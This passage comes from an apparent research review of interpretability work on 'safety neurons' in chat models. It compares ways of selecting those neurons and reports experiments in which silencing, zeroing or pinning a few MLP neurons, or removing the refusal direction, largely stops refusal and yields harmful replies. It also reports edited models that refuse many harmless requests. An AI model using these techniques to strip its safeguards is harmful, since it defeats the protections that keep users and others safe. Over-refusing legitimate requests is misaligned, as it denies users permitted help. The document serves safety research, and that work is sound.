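| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on a harmful prompt | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Activation on a harmless prompt | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Activation on the harmful prompt before safety training | 4 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
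| Change in logit gap per unit of activation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| **Score by change between models** | **1** | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Score by difference between prompts** | 0 | **3** | 0.5 |
| **Score by removal** | **5** | 3 | 1 |
| **Score by attribution** | 0.5 | 0.3 | **2** |

Neuron A is active on everything, B responds to harmful topics but barely affects refusal, and C activates weakly but strongly affects refusal. Each rule ranks them in a different order. Silencing C would lower the logit gap four times as much as silencing A, but only attribution ranks C first. Subtracting each neuron's attribution on the harmless prompt would remove A's general-purpose contribution, leaving A with 0, B with 0.3 and C with 1.

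Attribution also works better in real models, at least on ordinary text. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) used eight scoring rules to find small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, then tested whether each group was necessary and sufficient for the model's next-token prediction within at least one layer. Groups found by activation times gradient passed on 9.9% of prompts. The three rules that used only activations reached 2.5–2.7%, slightly less than the 2.9% for groups with shuffled members. One of these three multiplies the activation by the length of the output vector, which is also how Zhao and colleagues score MLP neurons. But the study didn't cover refusal, and none of its rules compared harmful with harmless prompts, so it isn't a direct test of either safety selector.

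### Consistent rankings can still be wrong

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested selectors by removing what each one picked. They ranked rows of weights in both attention and the MLPs, and removed a row by setting all its weights to zero. Zeroing a neuron's row in the gate or up projection silences the neuron, because its activation becomes zero. Zeroing a row of the down projection, as they define it, removes one of the numbers the whole MLP adds to the residual stream.

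The team first tested the selectors on general language ability. If a selector works, removing the rows it ranks as least important should not harm the model's performance much. They ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B using 128 samples of Wikipedia text, zeroed the bottom 30% and measured perplexity, which was 10.6 before any rows were zeroed. They repeated the ranking with only eight samples to see how stable it was.

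| Selector | Correlation between the two rankings | Perplexity after zeroing the bottom 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda (weight size × input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Integrated gradients and relevance propagation combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

Guessing evenly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing the rows chosen by the two most stable selectors made the model perform worse than that, so those rows included ones the model needed.

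A ranking can be stable simply because it hardly depends on the data. Eswar and colleagues also ranked rows by the average size of their weights, which uses no text and so gives the same ranking every time. But zeroing the bottom 30% of rows in this ranking raised perplexity to about a million.

Researchers often offer consistency as evidence that they have found the right safety neurons. *NeST* (2026) picks safety neurons with a simple classifier trained on activations. The selected sets overlapped by 76.8% on average when the random seed changed, and by 90.2% when the harmful prompts came from another dataset. This overlap shows only that the selection is repeatable, though the paper takes it as a sign that the neurons are involved in recognizing harm in general.

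Neurons can also recur because they matter for every kind of text. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied Zhao and colleagues' rule to four chat models with ten sets of harmful prompts. Depending on the model, 48–62% of the neurons picked with at least one set were picked with all ten. Li and colleagues then excluded the neurons that the rule also picked for harmless instructions, and the overlap fell to 14–19%. Requiring all ten sets to agree is a strict test, but the drop suggests that much of the original consistency came from general-purpose neurons.

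### Making models refuse more

Eswar and colleagues then tested whether selectors could find rows that specifically affect refusal. They tried to make four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B) refuse more by zeroing rows that promote compliance. They used five kinds of request (hate, crime, adult content, medical and legal).

For each kind of request, they took 64 pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts. They used attribution to measure how strongly each row pushed the logit gap, which they call the refusal margin, toward compliance. Their text defines this margin with the highest score in each group of opening tokens, but their algorithm uses the average. They ranked the rows within each layer separately for harmful and harmless prompts, then subtracted each row's harmless rank from its harmful rank. A row that ranks above 90% of its layer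 on harmful prompts and above 30% on harmless ones scores 0.6. They then lowered the scores of rows that matter for ordinary text and zeroed the rows that scored highest.

A separate classifier judged the replies to 500 new harmful prompts and 500 matched harmless ones. Before the change, Llama-3.1-8B refused between 2.4% of the harmful prompts (legal) and 48.8% (hate). Afterward it refused the following percentages:

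| Selector | Hate | Crime | Adult | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 82 | 91 | 49 | 74 | 48 |
| Integrated gradients | 84 | 84 | 54 | 58 | 54 |
| Both combined | 85 | 95 | 53 | 80 | 38 |
| Mean activation | 12 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Random rows | 38 | 30 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Layer-matched random rows | 27 | 26 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The attribution methods raised refusal to 82–95% on hate and crime prompts, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the settings that gave the most refusals on these same test prompts. Nearby settings gave rates within about 10 to 20 percentage points of these.

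The layer-matched sets are controls for the relevance-propagation sets, which gave refusal rates 46 to 77 points higher in a side-by-side comparison. The gap was largest for medical requests, but the control is least informative there. The medical and legal sets contained about 10% of all rows, and zeroing that many at random badly damages a model. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, this raised perplexity from 13 to about 7,000. The control models may have refused so rarely because they could no longer write a coherent refusal.

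The results for hate and crime are more convincing, because those sets were much smaller. The random rows also lacked the protection for ordinary language, but this can't explain the whole difference. Refusal still fell with the mean-activation sets, which had that protection and left perplexity at 13.

Eswar and colleagues define mean activation as the average size of a row's output. Herring and colleagues use the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so the failure of mean activation here isn't evidence against their selector. Eswar and colleagues also didn't test the change score or Zhao and colleagues' rule.

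The best attribution method depended on the model. On the two small Llama models, integrated gradients produced more refusals than relevance propagation in nine of ten comparisons. For adult content on Llama-3.2-1B, the refusal rate was 81% with integrated gradients and 41% with relevance propagation. Integrated gradients did better on three of the five kinds of request on Llama-3.1-8B, while relevance propagation did better on three of the five on Qwen3-8B. Eswar and colleagues suggest that a method works best when it favors the layers where a model computes refusal. But they didn't separately measure which layers those are, and the three-to-two splits on the 8B models are weak evidence that either method suits a model better.

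### The cost of the extra refusals

The edited models became much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that merely look dangerous. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of such harmless requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 30% before the attribution-based changes and 57–88% after them. The low refusal rate on the matched harmless prompts therefore understates how often the edited models refuse harmless requests, probably because those prompts were easier to recognize as safe.

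The changes also made the model worse at mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B originally solved 51% of the school-level problems in GSM8K, and its score fell by 22 to 34 percentage points after the changes for hate and crime. With the larger sets that relevance propagation needed for medical and legal requests, it solved none. Random sets lowered the score more for hate and crime, by 43 to 50 points, so attribution did find rows that mattered less for mathematics than random ones.

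Some of the extra refusals may also be superficial. The selectors were designed to find rows that affect the opening words of a reply, and the classifier is sensitive to the same kind of wording, so a model that had only learned to open with an apology could score well on both. Eswar and colleagues point out that the hate and crime changes also produced refusal rates of 76–98% on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. This shows the effect carries over to new prompts, but it doesn't rule out that only the wording changed, since they used the same classifier.

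### Different rows, similar effects

Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows picked by relevance propagation with the top 1% picked by integrated gradients. The overlap was only 3–6% in every model and for every kind of request, measured as the number of rows in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For hate requests on Llama-3.1-8B, each list has about 13,800 rows and the two share about 1,500, which is 11% of each list but 6% of the two combined. Random lists of the same size would overlap by about 0.5% of their combined rows.

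The same two methods agreed much more closely in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which used them to find neurons for a grammatical task in the small model Pythia-1B. Their top-50 lists shared 44 neurons. The length of the lists may explain part of the difference. In the same study, two versions of relevance propagation shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. For refusal, the original two methods may therefore both rank a small core of neurons highly, but comparing thousands of rows would hide that agreement.

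Eswar and colleagues instead conclude that refusal is redundant: many different sets of rows can produce it. Suppose the logit gap on a harmful prompt is −3, so the model complies, and 20 rows each lower the gap by 1. Zeroing any four of them raises the gap to 1, and the model refuses. There are 4,845 such sets of four, so two selectors could both succeed without sharing any rows.

Shilov and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in a group of six neurons that makes Llama-3.1-8B choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". When they silenced the other MLP neurons in those layers, removing any one of the six had almost no effect on the prediction, but removing all six changed it completely. Other behaviors are less redundant. Removing one neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text was enough to disrupt the prediction.

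For refusal, the evidence of redundancy is good but incomplete. The two methods' lists shared some rows, which could have produced much of the effect. Zeroing only the shared rows, and then only the others, would test this. The experiment also removed rows that promote compliance, so it shows that there are many ways to make a model refuse more, but not that the neurons behind its existing refusals are equally interchangeable. Eswar and colleagues say they didn't test whether any of the rows are necessary.

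### What counts as "the safety neurons"?

If many sets work, a model has no single list of safety neurons. In the example with 20 rows, four are enough to change the reply, all 20 contribute, and none belongs to every working set. The number of "safety rows" could be four, 20 or zero, depending on the definition. Published figures such as 0.1%, 0.5% or 5% of neurons have the same problem. Each is the size of a set found with one selector and tested with one intervention. That size may be neither the minimum that works nor the total number of neurons involved.

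Whether a neuron counts as a safety neuron depends as much on the intervention as on the selector. Suppose a neuron has the same activation before and after safety training, and the trained model relies on it to refuse. Silencing it would end refusals, but copying its activation into the model from before safety training would change nothing. The neuron would therefore qualify in the first experiment but not in the second. A claim about safety neurons is complete only if it specifies the model, the selector, the prompts and the intervention. To call one set "the" safety neurons, researchers would also have to show that the model stops refusing without it and that no other set can take its place.

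## Does silencing a few neurons stop a model from refusing?

Silencing a small set of neurons often makes a chat model much less likely to refuse, but the effect varies widely between models. In a comparison of eight models, refusals almost disappeared in one and fell by only about a third in another. Researchers have also suppressed refusal by forcing a single neuron to an unnatural value, which is a different intervention from silencing it.

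### Silencing 0.1% of MLP neurons

Herring and colleagues silenced the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose average activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B this comes to about 460 neurons. They tested eight Llama and Qwen instruct models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and counted refusals by keyword matching. They report two sets of results, one with neurons chosen using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and one with neurons chosen using only eight of each. The refusal rates, in percent, were:

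| Model | Before, 100 + 100 prompts | After | Before, 8 + 8 prompts | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90 | 34 | 43 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 47 | 58 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 34 | 89 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86 | 18 | 73 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93 | 12 | 97 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 58 | 93 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 2 | 83 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78 | 8 | 66 | 5 |

With the larger prompt set, the average refusal rate fell from 87% to 27%. Herring and colleagues summarize the effect as a drop of more than half, which holds for six of the eight models in these results and all eight in the other results.

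The choice of prompts seems to matter, but using more prompts did not reliably lead to a more effective set of neurons. Llama-3.1-8B still refused 34% of requests when neurons chosen with the larger prompt set were silenced, and 5% with the smaller one. Qwen2.5-7B refused 2% with the larger set and 13% with the smaller. The comparison is flawed, however, because the unmodified models also refused at different rates in the two sets of results. The gap was largest for Llama-3.2-1B, at 90% and 43%. Herring and colleagues attribute these differences to the prompts used to choose the neurons, but those prompts can't affect an unmodified model, so something else must have differed. Llama-3.1-8B's starting rates were almost equal, so the prompts are a more plausible explanation for its results after silencing.

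Silencing did little general damage. Average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within one point of the original model's, and repeated phrases made up no more than about 4% of the replies. But the study reports no control with random neurons, so silencing other equally active neurons in the same late layers might also reduce refusals.

The effect was also smaller on a stricter measure. Herring and colleagues had a model judge rate the replies with the StrongREJECT rubric, from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Scores rose by an average of 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models, while refusals, as counted by keyword matching, fell by 54 and 67 percentage points. Many of the Llama replies may have lost their stock refusal phrases without becoming much more harmful.

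### Removing weights in attention and the MLPs

Zhao and colleagues did include a random control when they set about 0.5% of a model's weight rows and columns to zero. Their result for Llama-2-7B-Chat also held in two other models. The table shows the average rate of harmful replies on three sets of requests and the average score on MMLU and GSM8K, both as percentages.

| Model | Harmful replies, unmodified | Random rows and columns removed | Selected ones removed | Test score, before → after selected removal |
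|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2 | 6.0 | 87.2 | 36.5 → 34.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0 | 21.9 | 82.8 | 70.6 → 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.6 | 86.5 | 51.4 → 50.3 |

Removing the selected weights lowered test scores by only about one percentage point more than removing random weights did, so the selected weights mattered far more for refusal than for general ability.

The experiment removed the selected rows and columns from both attention and the MLPs in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and most of them were in attention, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of MLP neurons. Removing attention weights may stop the signal that a request is harmful from reaching the MLP neurons that would produce a refusal, even if those neurons are intact.

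The smallest part of attention that researchers usually remove is a head, one of several units that work in parallel in each attention layer. *Perturbation Probing*, by Liu and colleagues, cites a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues in which removing one head from Llama-2 raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 64%. But in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), removing any single one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B did not change the refusal rate. Larger removals made the model produce gibberish, which the scoring counted as compliance, so refusal only appeared to end.

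### Altering a single neuron

Kazemi and colleagues found that altering a single MLP neuron suppressed refusal in five Qwen3 and two Llama-3.1 models, which ranged from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by combining the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts with a gradient-based estimate of each neuron's effect on refusal phrases, then kept the most effective of a few candidates.

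A model judge found that an average of 91.7% of replies to 100 JailbreakBench requests not used in the selection were coherent and did not refuse. Llama Guard labeled 91.9% of the replies unsafe, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. The first judge's figure ranged from 77% for Qwen3-1.7B to 98% for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The intervention also made most of the models less capable. MMLU scores fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and by 18.2 points in Llama-3.1-70B. GSM8K scores fell by only 1.2 points on average. In a second version, the size of the change depended on how strongly the neuron responded to the prompt. This reduced the average MMLU loss to 0.6 points and still suppressed refusal on 90.4% of requests. But MMLU consists of harmless questions, on which this version barely changes the neuron, so the better score doesn't show that the model keeps its abilities when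 the full change is applied.

Kazemi and colleagues stopped refusals by pinning a single neuron at a value with the opposite sign from its usual activation on harmful prompts, and a few to a few dozen times as large. They conclude that individual neurons control refusal and that safety is not robustly distributed across a model's weights. The experiment doesn't establish this, because pinning the neuron this way does more than silence it, and they don't separately report the effect of only setting it to zero. Their result shows that one neuron can override refusal, but not that refusal normally depends on it.

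### How pinning differs from silencing

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, offers a way to compare the two interventions. Before a later layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales it to a standard size, so the stream's direction matters much more than its length. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on how far it turns the stream. If the neuron's output vector is at right angles to the stream, the angle is given by

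tan(angle) = (change in activation × length of output vector) / length of residual stream

Suppose the neuron's output vector has length 1, and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to it and has length 10. Suppose also that the neuron's activation is 2 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one.

| Intervention | Turn on harmful prompt | Turn on harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing (activation 0) | 11° | 0° |
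| Pinning at −10 | 56° | 45° |

Silencing removes a small contribution on the harmful prompt and has no effect on the harmless one. Pinning adds a large vector to the residual stream on every prompt, including questions about geography or algebra. This probably explains why pinning lowered MMLU scores so much more than silencing hundreds of neurons did.

In Liu's experiments, small changes had little effect, moderate ones changed the model's behavior, and large ones reduced its output to repetition or scrambled text. The neurons that suppressed refusal did not subtract it directly. The output vectors of two such neurons in Qwen2.5-3B had cosine similarities of only 0.02 and 0.04 with the direction that separates refusal from compliance, about what random vectors would give. Liu concludes that the neuron changes the outcome of a mechanism that already exists in later layers, rather than computing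 refusal itself. The measurements fit this conclusion, although the detailed evidence comes from a handful of neurons.

Pinning can also fail for reasons unrelated to how a model stores safety. None of the four refusal neurons that Liu pinned in Gemma-3-4B could change the direction of the residual stream enough to stop refusal. Gemma rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the stream, which limits the influence of any one neuron. The failure of pinning in Gemma is therefore not evidence that it spreads refusal over more neurons than Llama does.

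### Why published sets range from 20,000 neurons to one

The studies changed different things, in different ways and for different purposes:

| Study | What it changed | Intervention | Effect tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 20,000 MLP neurons | Copying from an aligned model | Making an unaligned model safer |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 0.5% of weight rows and columns, including attention | Setting to zero | Stopping refusal |
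| Herring and colleagues | 0.1% of MLP neurons | Silencing | Stopping refusal |
| Liu and colleagues | 50 MLP neurons | Silencing | Changing refusal, though mostly its wording changed |
| Kazemi and colleagues | One MLP neuron | Pinning | Stopping refusal |

All of these sizes could be correct for the same model. Suppose safety training raises the activations of 16 neurons from 0 to 1 on a harmful prompt, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit gap between refusal and compliance. The gap rises from −10.5 to 5.5, so the model refuses.

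- Copying 11 of the activations into the untrained model raises its gap to 0.5, which is enough for a refusal.
- Silencing six of the neurons in the trained model lowers its gap to −0.5, which is enough for compliance.
- Pinning one of them at −5 instead of 1 also lowers the gap to −0.5.

The number of "safety neurons" is therefore 11, six or one, depending on the experiment. If training had used 11 neurons to raise the gap only to 0.5, restoring refusal would take all 11, but silencing any one of them would stop the model from refusing.

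Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the extreme cases as logic gates. If a behavior needs both of two components (an AND gate), a researcher must restore both to bring it back but can break it by removing one. If either component is enough (an OR gate), restoring one brings the behavior back, but breaking it requires removing both. The Hydra effect works something like an OR gate, because backup components take over from a silenced one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, leaving 30% of the original component's effect visible. Such backups could be one reason Qwen2.5-3B still refused more than half of the requests after silencing, but the selector may also have missed important neurons.

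This arithmetic may also explain why refusal can fail suddenly. Silencing five of the 16 neurons leaves the gap at 0.5 and the model still refuses, but silencing a sixth makes it comply. As Zhao and colleagues removed more of their selected rows and columns, the rate of harmful replies jumped when the share removed reached about 0.1% of the total in Mistral, 0.15% in Llama-3 and 0.3% in Llama-2.

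Some researchers also chose the sizes in advance. Herring and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.1% for every model, and Kazemi and colleagues set out to learn whether one neuron could be enough.

### Several neurons can each suppress refusal

Refusal probably doesn't depend on one neuron alone, because altering any one of several neurons can suppress it. Kazemi and colleagues found three neurons in Qwen3-14B that each suppressed refusal when altered separately. Liu studied six in Llama-3.1-8B, including the one that Kazemi and colleagues had found in that model. Altering one neuron at a time produced coherent replies without a refusal to between 29% and 96% of 24 requests, depending on the neuron. Only three of the six often led to replies with usable harmful content.

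In Qwen3-14B, altering one of the three neurons made refusal fail even though the other two were unchanged. If each neuron could sustain refusal alone, the other two should have been enough, so the neurons are not necessarily backups for one another. Refusal may need all three, or a large change in any one neuron's activation may outweigh the others' contributions. Silencing them one at a time and then together would help to distinguish these explanations.

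Training also affects how much a model's refusals depend on a small set of neurons. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) ranked MLP neurons by how much silencing each one was likely to weaken refusal. They then retrained the models with the top neurons switched off, along with a random share of the others at each step, so the models had to learn to refuse without relying on any fixed group. After training, they switched all the neurons back on.

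They tested the models on 313 harmful requests before and after pruning the neurons that seemed most important for safety. Pruning raised the number of unsafe replies from 14 to 279 in the original Qwen2.5-7B, but only from zero to nine in the retrained version. A version with more conventional safety training went from zero to 245, so additional safety training alone doesn't explain the improvement. The two training methods differed much less in Llama-3.2-3B, where pruning led to 176 unsafe replies from the original model, 22 after conventional training and seven after the new method. How easily a model loses its refusals therefore depends partly on how its developers trained it, and the size of the neuron set measured in one version of a model may not apply to another.

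### Comparison with removing the refusal direction

Kazemi and colleagues also removed Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction at every layer of their seven models, and found that this worked about as well as pinning a single neuron. According to the model judge, the models gave coherent replies without a refusal on 93.1% of requests, compared with 91.7% for pinning. But removing the direction lowered MMLU scores by only 0.3 points on average, compared with 8.8 for pinning.

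Herring and colleagues also tested two of the models on the same benchmark. The first three columns below show the percentage of requests that the models did not refuse. Herring and colleagues measured this by keyword matching, so small differences between their figures and the others mean little.

| Model | Silencing 0.1% of neurons | Pinning one neuron | Removing the direction | MMLU change, pinning | MMLU change, direction |
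|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 or 95 | 98 | 96 | −8.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82 or 88 | 89 | 95 | −18.2 | −0.1 |

Herring and colleagues present silencing as a way to avoid the loss of quality that comes with changing the residual stream. They compared it with steering, which made the output of most models highly repetitive at full strength, but not with removing the refusal direction. The figures from Kazemi and colleagues suggest that removal does little harm to general ability, so silencing may not preserve quality any better than removal does.

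Removing the refusal direction has a broader effect than changing one neuron, because it erases that part of the stream whichever neurons or attention heads wrote it, without requiring anyone to identify them. Pinning one neuron can also disrupt refusal, but that neuron need not be a major source of the direction. In two of the seven models, the neuron Kazemi and colleagues chose had the output vector closest to the refusal direction in its layer. The cosine similarities were still only 0.19 and 0.17, so most of what the neuron wrote into the stream was in other directions.

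## Do these neurons decide whether the model refuses, or only how it words the refusal?

Some small sets of neurons affect whether a model helps, while others mostly control how it words a refusal. Liu and colleagues found 50 neurons of the second kind in Qwen3-4B. When they silenced these neurons, the model dropped its stock refusal on most harmful requests but almost never gave harmful help. One study changed whether the same model helps by holding a single neuron's activation at a fixed value.

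### How perturbation probing picks neurons

Liu and colleagues select neurons with a method they call perturbation probing. They run the model on a harmful request and on a slightly misspelled version of it. A person can still read the misspelled version, but the model splits it into different tokens. This disrupts the model's recognition of sensitive words, so neurons that respond to the misspelling may be involved in refusal.

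They score each neuron by its signed importance:

I = c × Δa

Here Δa is the change in the neuron's activation between the two versions. The coupling, c, is how much one unit of activation would raise the logit gap between refusal and compliance if the neuron's output vector went straight to the model's output. It depends only on the weights. A neuron pushes toward refusal when its activation has the same sign as its coupling.

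In the toy example from the first section, a larger first number in the residual stream made refusal more likely. Suppose that each unit of that number adds 1 to the logit gap, and that misspelling the request changes the three activations as follows:

| Neuron | Output vector | Coupling | Activation, original | Activation, misspelled | Change | Signed importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.86 | 0.86 | −2 | −2 |
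| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | −1.76 | −0.76 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 0 | −0.54 | −2.54 | −2 | 0 |

The misspelling lowers the gap by 2.5, mostly through neuron 1. Neuron 3 changes just as much but scores zero because it has no direct effect on the gap. In Qwen3-4B, ranking neurons only by how much they changed worked badly. Silencing the top 50 in that ranking lowered the gap less than silencing the top 10, because silencing some of the added neurons had the opposite effect.

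The rule can miss important neurons. A neuron with a coupling of 1 and an activation of 3 on both versions would score zero, although silencing it would lower the gap by 3. The coupling also ignores a neuron's effects through later layers, so the rule favors neurons close to the output. All 50 neurons that Liu and colleagues picked were in the last fifth of the model's layers.

### Tests on the logit gap

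The 50 neurons are 0.014% of the 350,208 in Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues chose them with 16 harmful prompts and then intervened on them in several ways:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Silencing the 50 neurons | Gap falls by 64% |
| Silencing 50 random neurons in the same layers | Gap changes by 0.2% |
| Silencing 50 random neurons in early layers | Gap changes by 0.7% |
| Copying the 50 activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones | Accounts for 89.5% of the gap; the model refuses all six prompts tested |
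| Copying the 50 activations from the original requests into the misspelled ones | Gap returns to 107.7% of its original size |

The effect carried over to 200 HarmBench requests not used in the selection, where silencing the neurons lowered the gap by 57%.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the fall in the gap by adding up each neuron's coupling times its activation, a sum that leaves out any effect on later layers. The prediction was within 4% of the measured fall, so these neurons act almost directly on the scores of the opening words. By contrast, the single neurons that *Leverage Is Not Reach* examined seem to work through later layers.

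Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons are necessary and sufficient for the logit gap, and the tests support this. But the gap describes only the first token of a reply. Even the six refusals of harmless prompts are weak evidence, because a reply that opens as a refusal may not end as one. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied questions that small models could not answer correctly. Pushing the residual stream in a chosen direction made Qwen3-1.7B open every reply with a refusal phrase, but the model actually refused in only about a third of them and went back to answering the question in the rest.

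### What the model wrote instead

Liu and colleagues then silenced the 50 neurons and had the model reply to 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection. They report that the form of the reply changed on 80% of the prompts. The main changes were:

| New reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A warning about harm, with no usable help | 296 | 57% |
| Unclear or hedged | 96 | 18% |
| Compliance, with a disclaimer | 3 | 0.6% |

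The warnings were often already part of the original refusals. When asked for a hacking tutorial, the unmodified model wrote that it was unable to assist, then that hacking is illegal and unethical. The altered model left out the first sentence and expanded on the second. A few replies about suicide became firmer refusals. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which form of refusal the model uses, not whether it refuses.

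For the 296 warnings, this is convincing. The 96 unclear replies are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues find them more worrying because some begin to produce what the user asked for before changing course. One published example opens like an article calling climate change a myth, as the user had requested. If every unclear reply had gone on to comply, the compliance rate would be 19% rather than 0.6%. The labels can also overcount compliance, since the published example of compliance reads mostly as a warning that hacking voting systems is illegal. Liu and colleagues do not report checking the labels with human raters or an independent judge.

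### Three layers of safety behavior

As Liu and colleagues silenced more neurons, the replies changed in stages. They interpret these as three layers of safety behavior:

- **Stock refusals.** The model says that it can't help. Silencing the top 50 neurons largely removes this.
- **Warnings.** The model says that the act is illegal or dangerous. This was the typical reply with 50 to 200 neurons silenced, and warnings still appeared with 500 silenced.
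- **Factual objections.** With more than 200 neurons silenced, the model argues against the harmful premise of the request. Liu and colleagues found no intervention that removed this behavior.

In their view, safety training adds the stock refusals on top of knowledge about harm that the model gained in pretraining. Attention and the residual stream carry that knowledge, so silencing MLP neurons near the output doesn't remove it.

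Other work makes the separation between refusals and warnings plausible. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that in GPT-OSS, the direction for recognizing a harmful request had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the direction for refusing it. A model could therefore lose its usual refusal and still represent the request as harmful. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) found a similar change of wording in Gemma-2-9B. Removing features linked to harmful requests from a late layer changed some replies from first-person refusals to third-person warnings about the danger.

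There is less evidence for the order and strength of the layers. Liu and colleagues give counts for the replies with 50 neurons silenced, but only describe the replies with more silenced. Their claim that factual objections are "indestructible" applies only to the interventions they tried, and it seems to conflict with another result in the same paper.

### Why 12 of 14 refusals appeared to flip

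In a separate test, Liu and colleagues report that silencing the top 50 neurons made Qwen3-4B comply with 12 of 14 requests that it had refused. Silencing 1,000 neurons made it comply with all 14. The 86% compliance rate with 50 neurons silenced is hard to reconcile with three cases out of 520.

The choice of prompts doesn't explain much of the difference. The 14 requests were among the 16 that Liu and colleagues used to find the neurons, but the logit gap fell almost as much on new prompts.

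Different definitions of compliance are a more likely cause. The labels for the 520 replies included a separate one for warnings without usable help. The smaller test used only two labels, refusal and compliance, and the paper doesn't specify which one warnings received. If every reply without a stock refusal counts as compliance, the 296 warnings, 96 unclear replies and three compliant replies give a compliance rate of 76%, close to the smaller test's 12 out of 14. The same test on Llama-3.2-3B also suggests a loose definition. With 1,000 neurons silenced, all 12 refusals flipped, but about half of the new replies were degraded text.

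Replies in the smaller test stopped at 60 tokens, or roughly 45 words, which is enough to show that the opening has changed but often too little to show whether the model goes on to give instructions. The paper gives no length for the 520 replies, so some of them may also have ended before the outcome was clear.

The first word of a response can misrepresent the rest, as Liu and colleagues' work on another behavior shows. They silenced 10 neurons that help Qwen3.5-2B correct false claims, then asked it to confirm that London is the capital of France. The model answered yes, but then said that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris. A test based only on the first word would have wrongly counted this response as agreement with the false claim.

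The logit gap has a related weakness. In an unmodified model, a positive gap predicts refusal well. Silencing the neurons left about a third of the original gap, so the average was still positive, yet most replies no longer opened with a stock refusal. The gap compares words such as "Sorry" with words such as "Sure", but a warning may begin with something else, such as the name of the crime. The gap can therefore stay positive when the model switches from stock refusals to warnings.

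### Neurons that change the outcome

Kazemi and colleagues got a very different result in Qwen3-4B. When they pinned one neuron, 98% of the model's replies were coherent and did not refuse. They used judges instead of keyword matching, partly because a model can apologize and then give harmful content anyway. The replies were up to 512 tokens long.

A judge that looks only for refusals might count a warning as compliance. Their second judge, Llama Guard, should not flag a plain warning as unsafe, yet it flagged about 92% of replies across their seven models. Errors by Llama Guard probably don't explain such a high figure. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a 2026 study of refusal in several model architectures, human raters agreed with Llama Guard on 94.8% of 97 replies. All five disagreements were replies that Llama Guard wrongly counted as compliance, so it has a small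 bias in that direction.

The two results for Qwen3-4B can both be right, because the studies altered different neurons. Kazemi and colleagues searched only the first two-thirds of the layers, while Liu and colleagues' 50 neurons were all in the last fifth. A neuron in an earlier layer can change what many later layers compute, including whether the model refuses, while one near the output influences fewer layers and may mostly affect the wording.

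The selection rules also made these outcomes more likely. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the first token, while Kazemi and colleagues made their final choice by how much the model complied in full replies. Kazemi and colleagues also intervened more strongly, pinning the neuron far beyond its normal range. The comparison therefore can't show whether the layer, the selection rule or the strength of the intervention caused the different results.

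*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found real compliance without such extreme values. The study covered ten vision-language models, which accept both images and text. Its "neurons" include single values in attention outputs and in the two MLP branches whose product is the activation. The researchers looked for values that differed between harmful requests the model refused and safe ones it answered, then kept those that made the model less likely to open with a refusal when reset to their average on safe requests.

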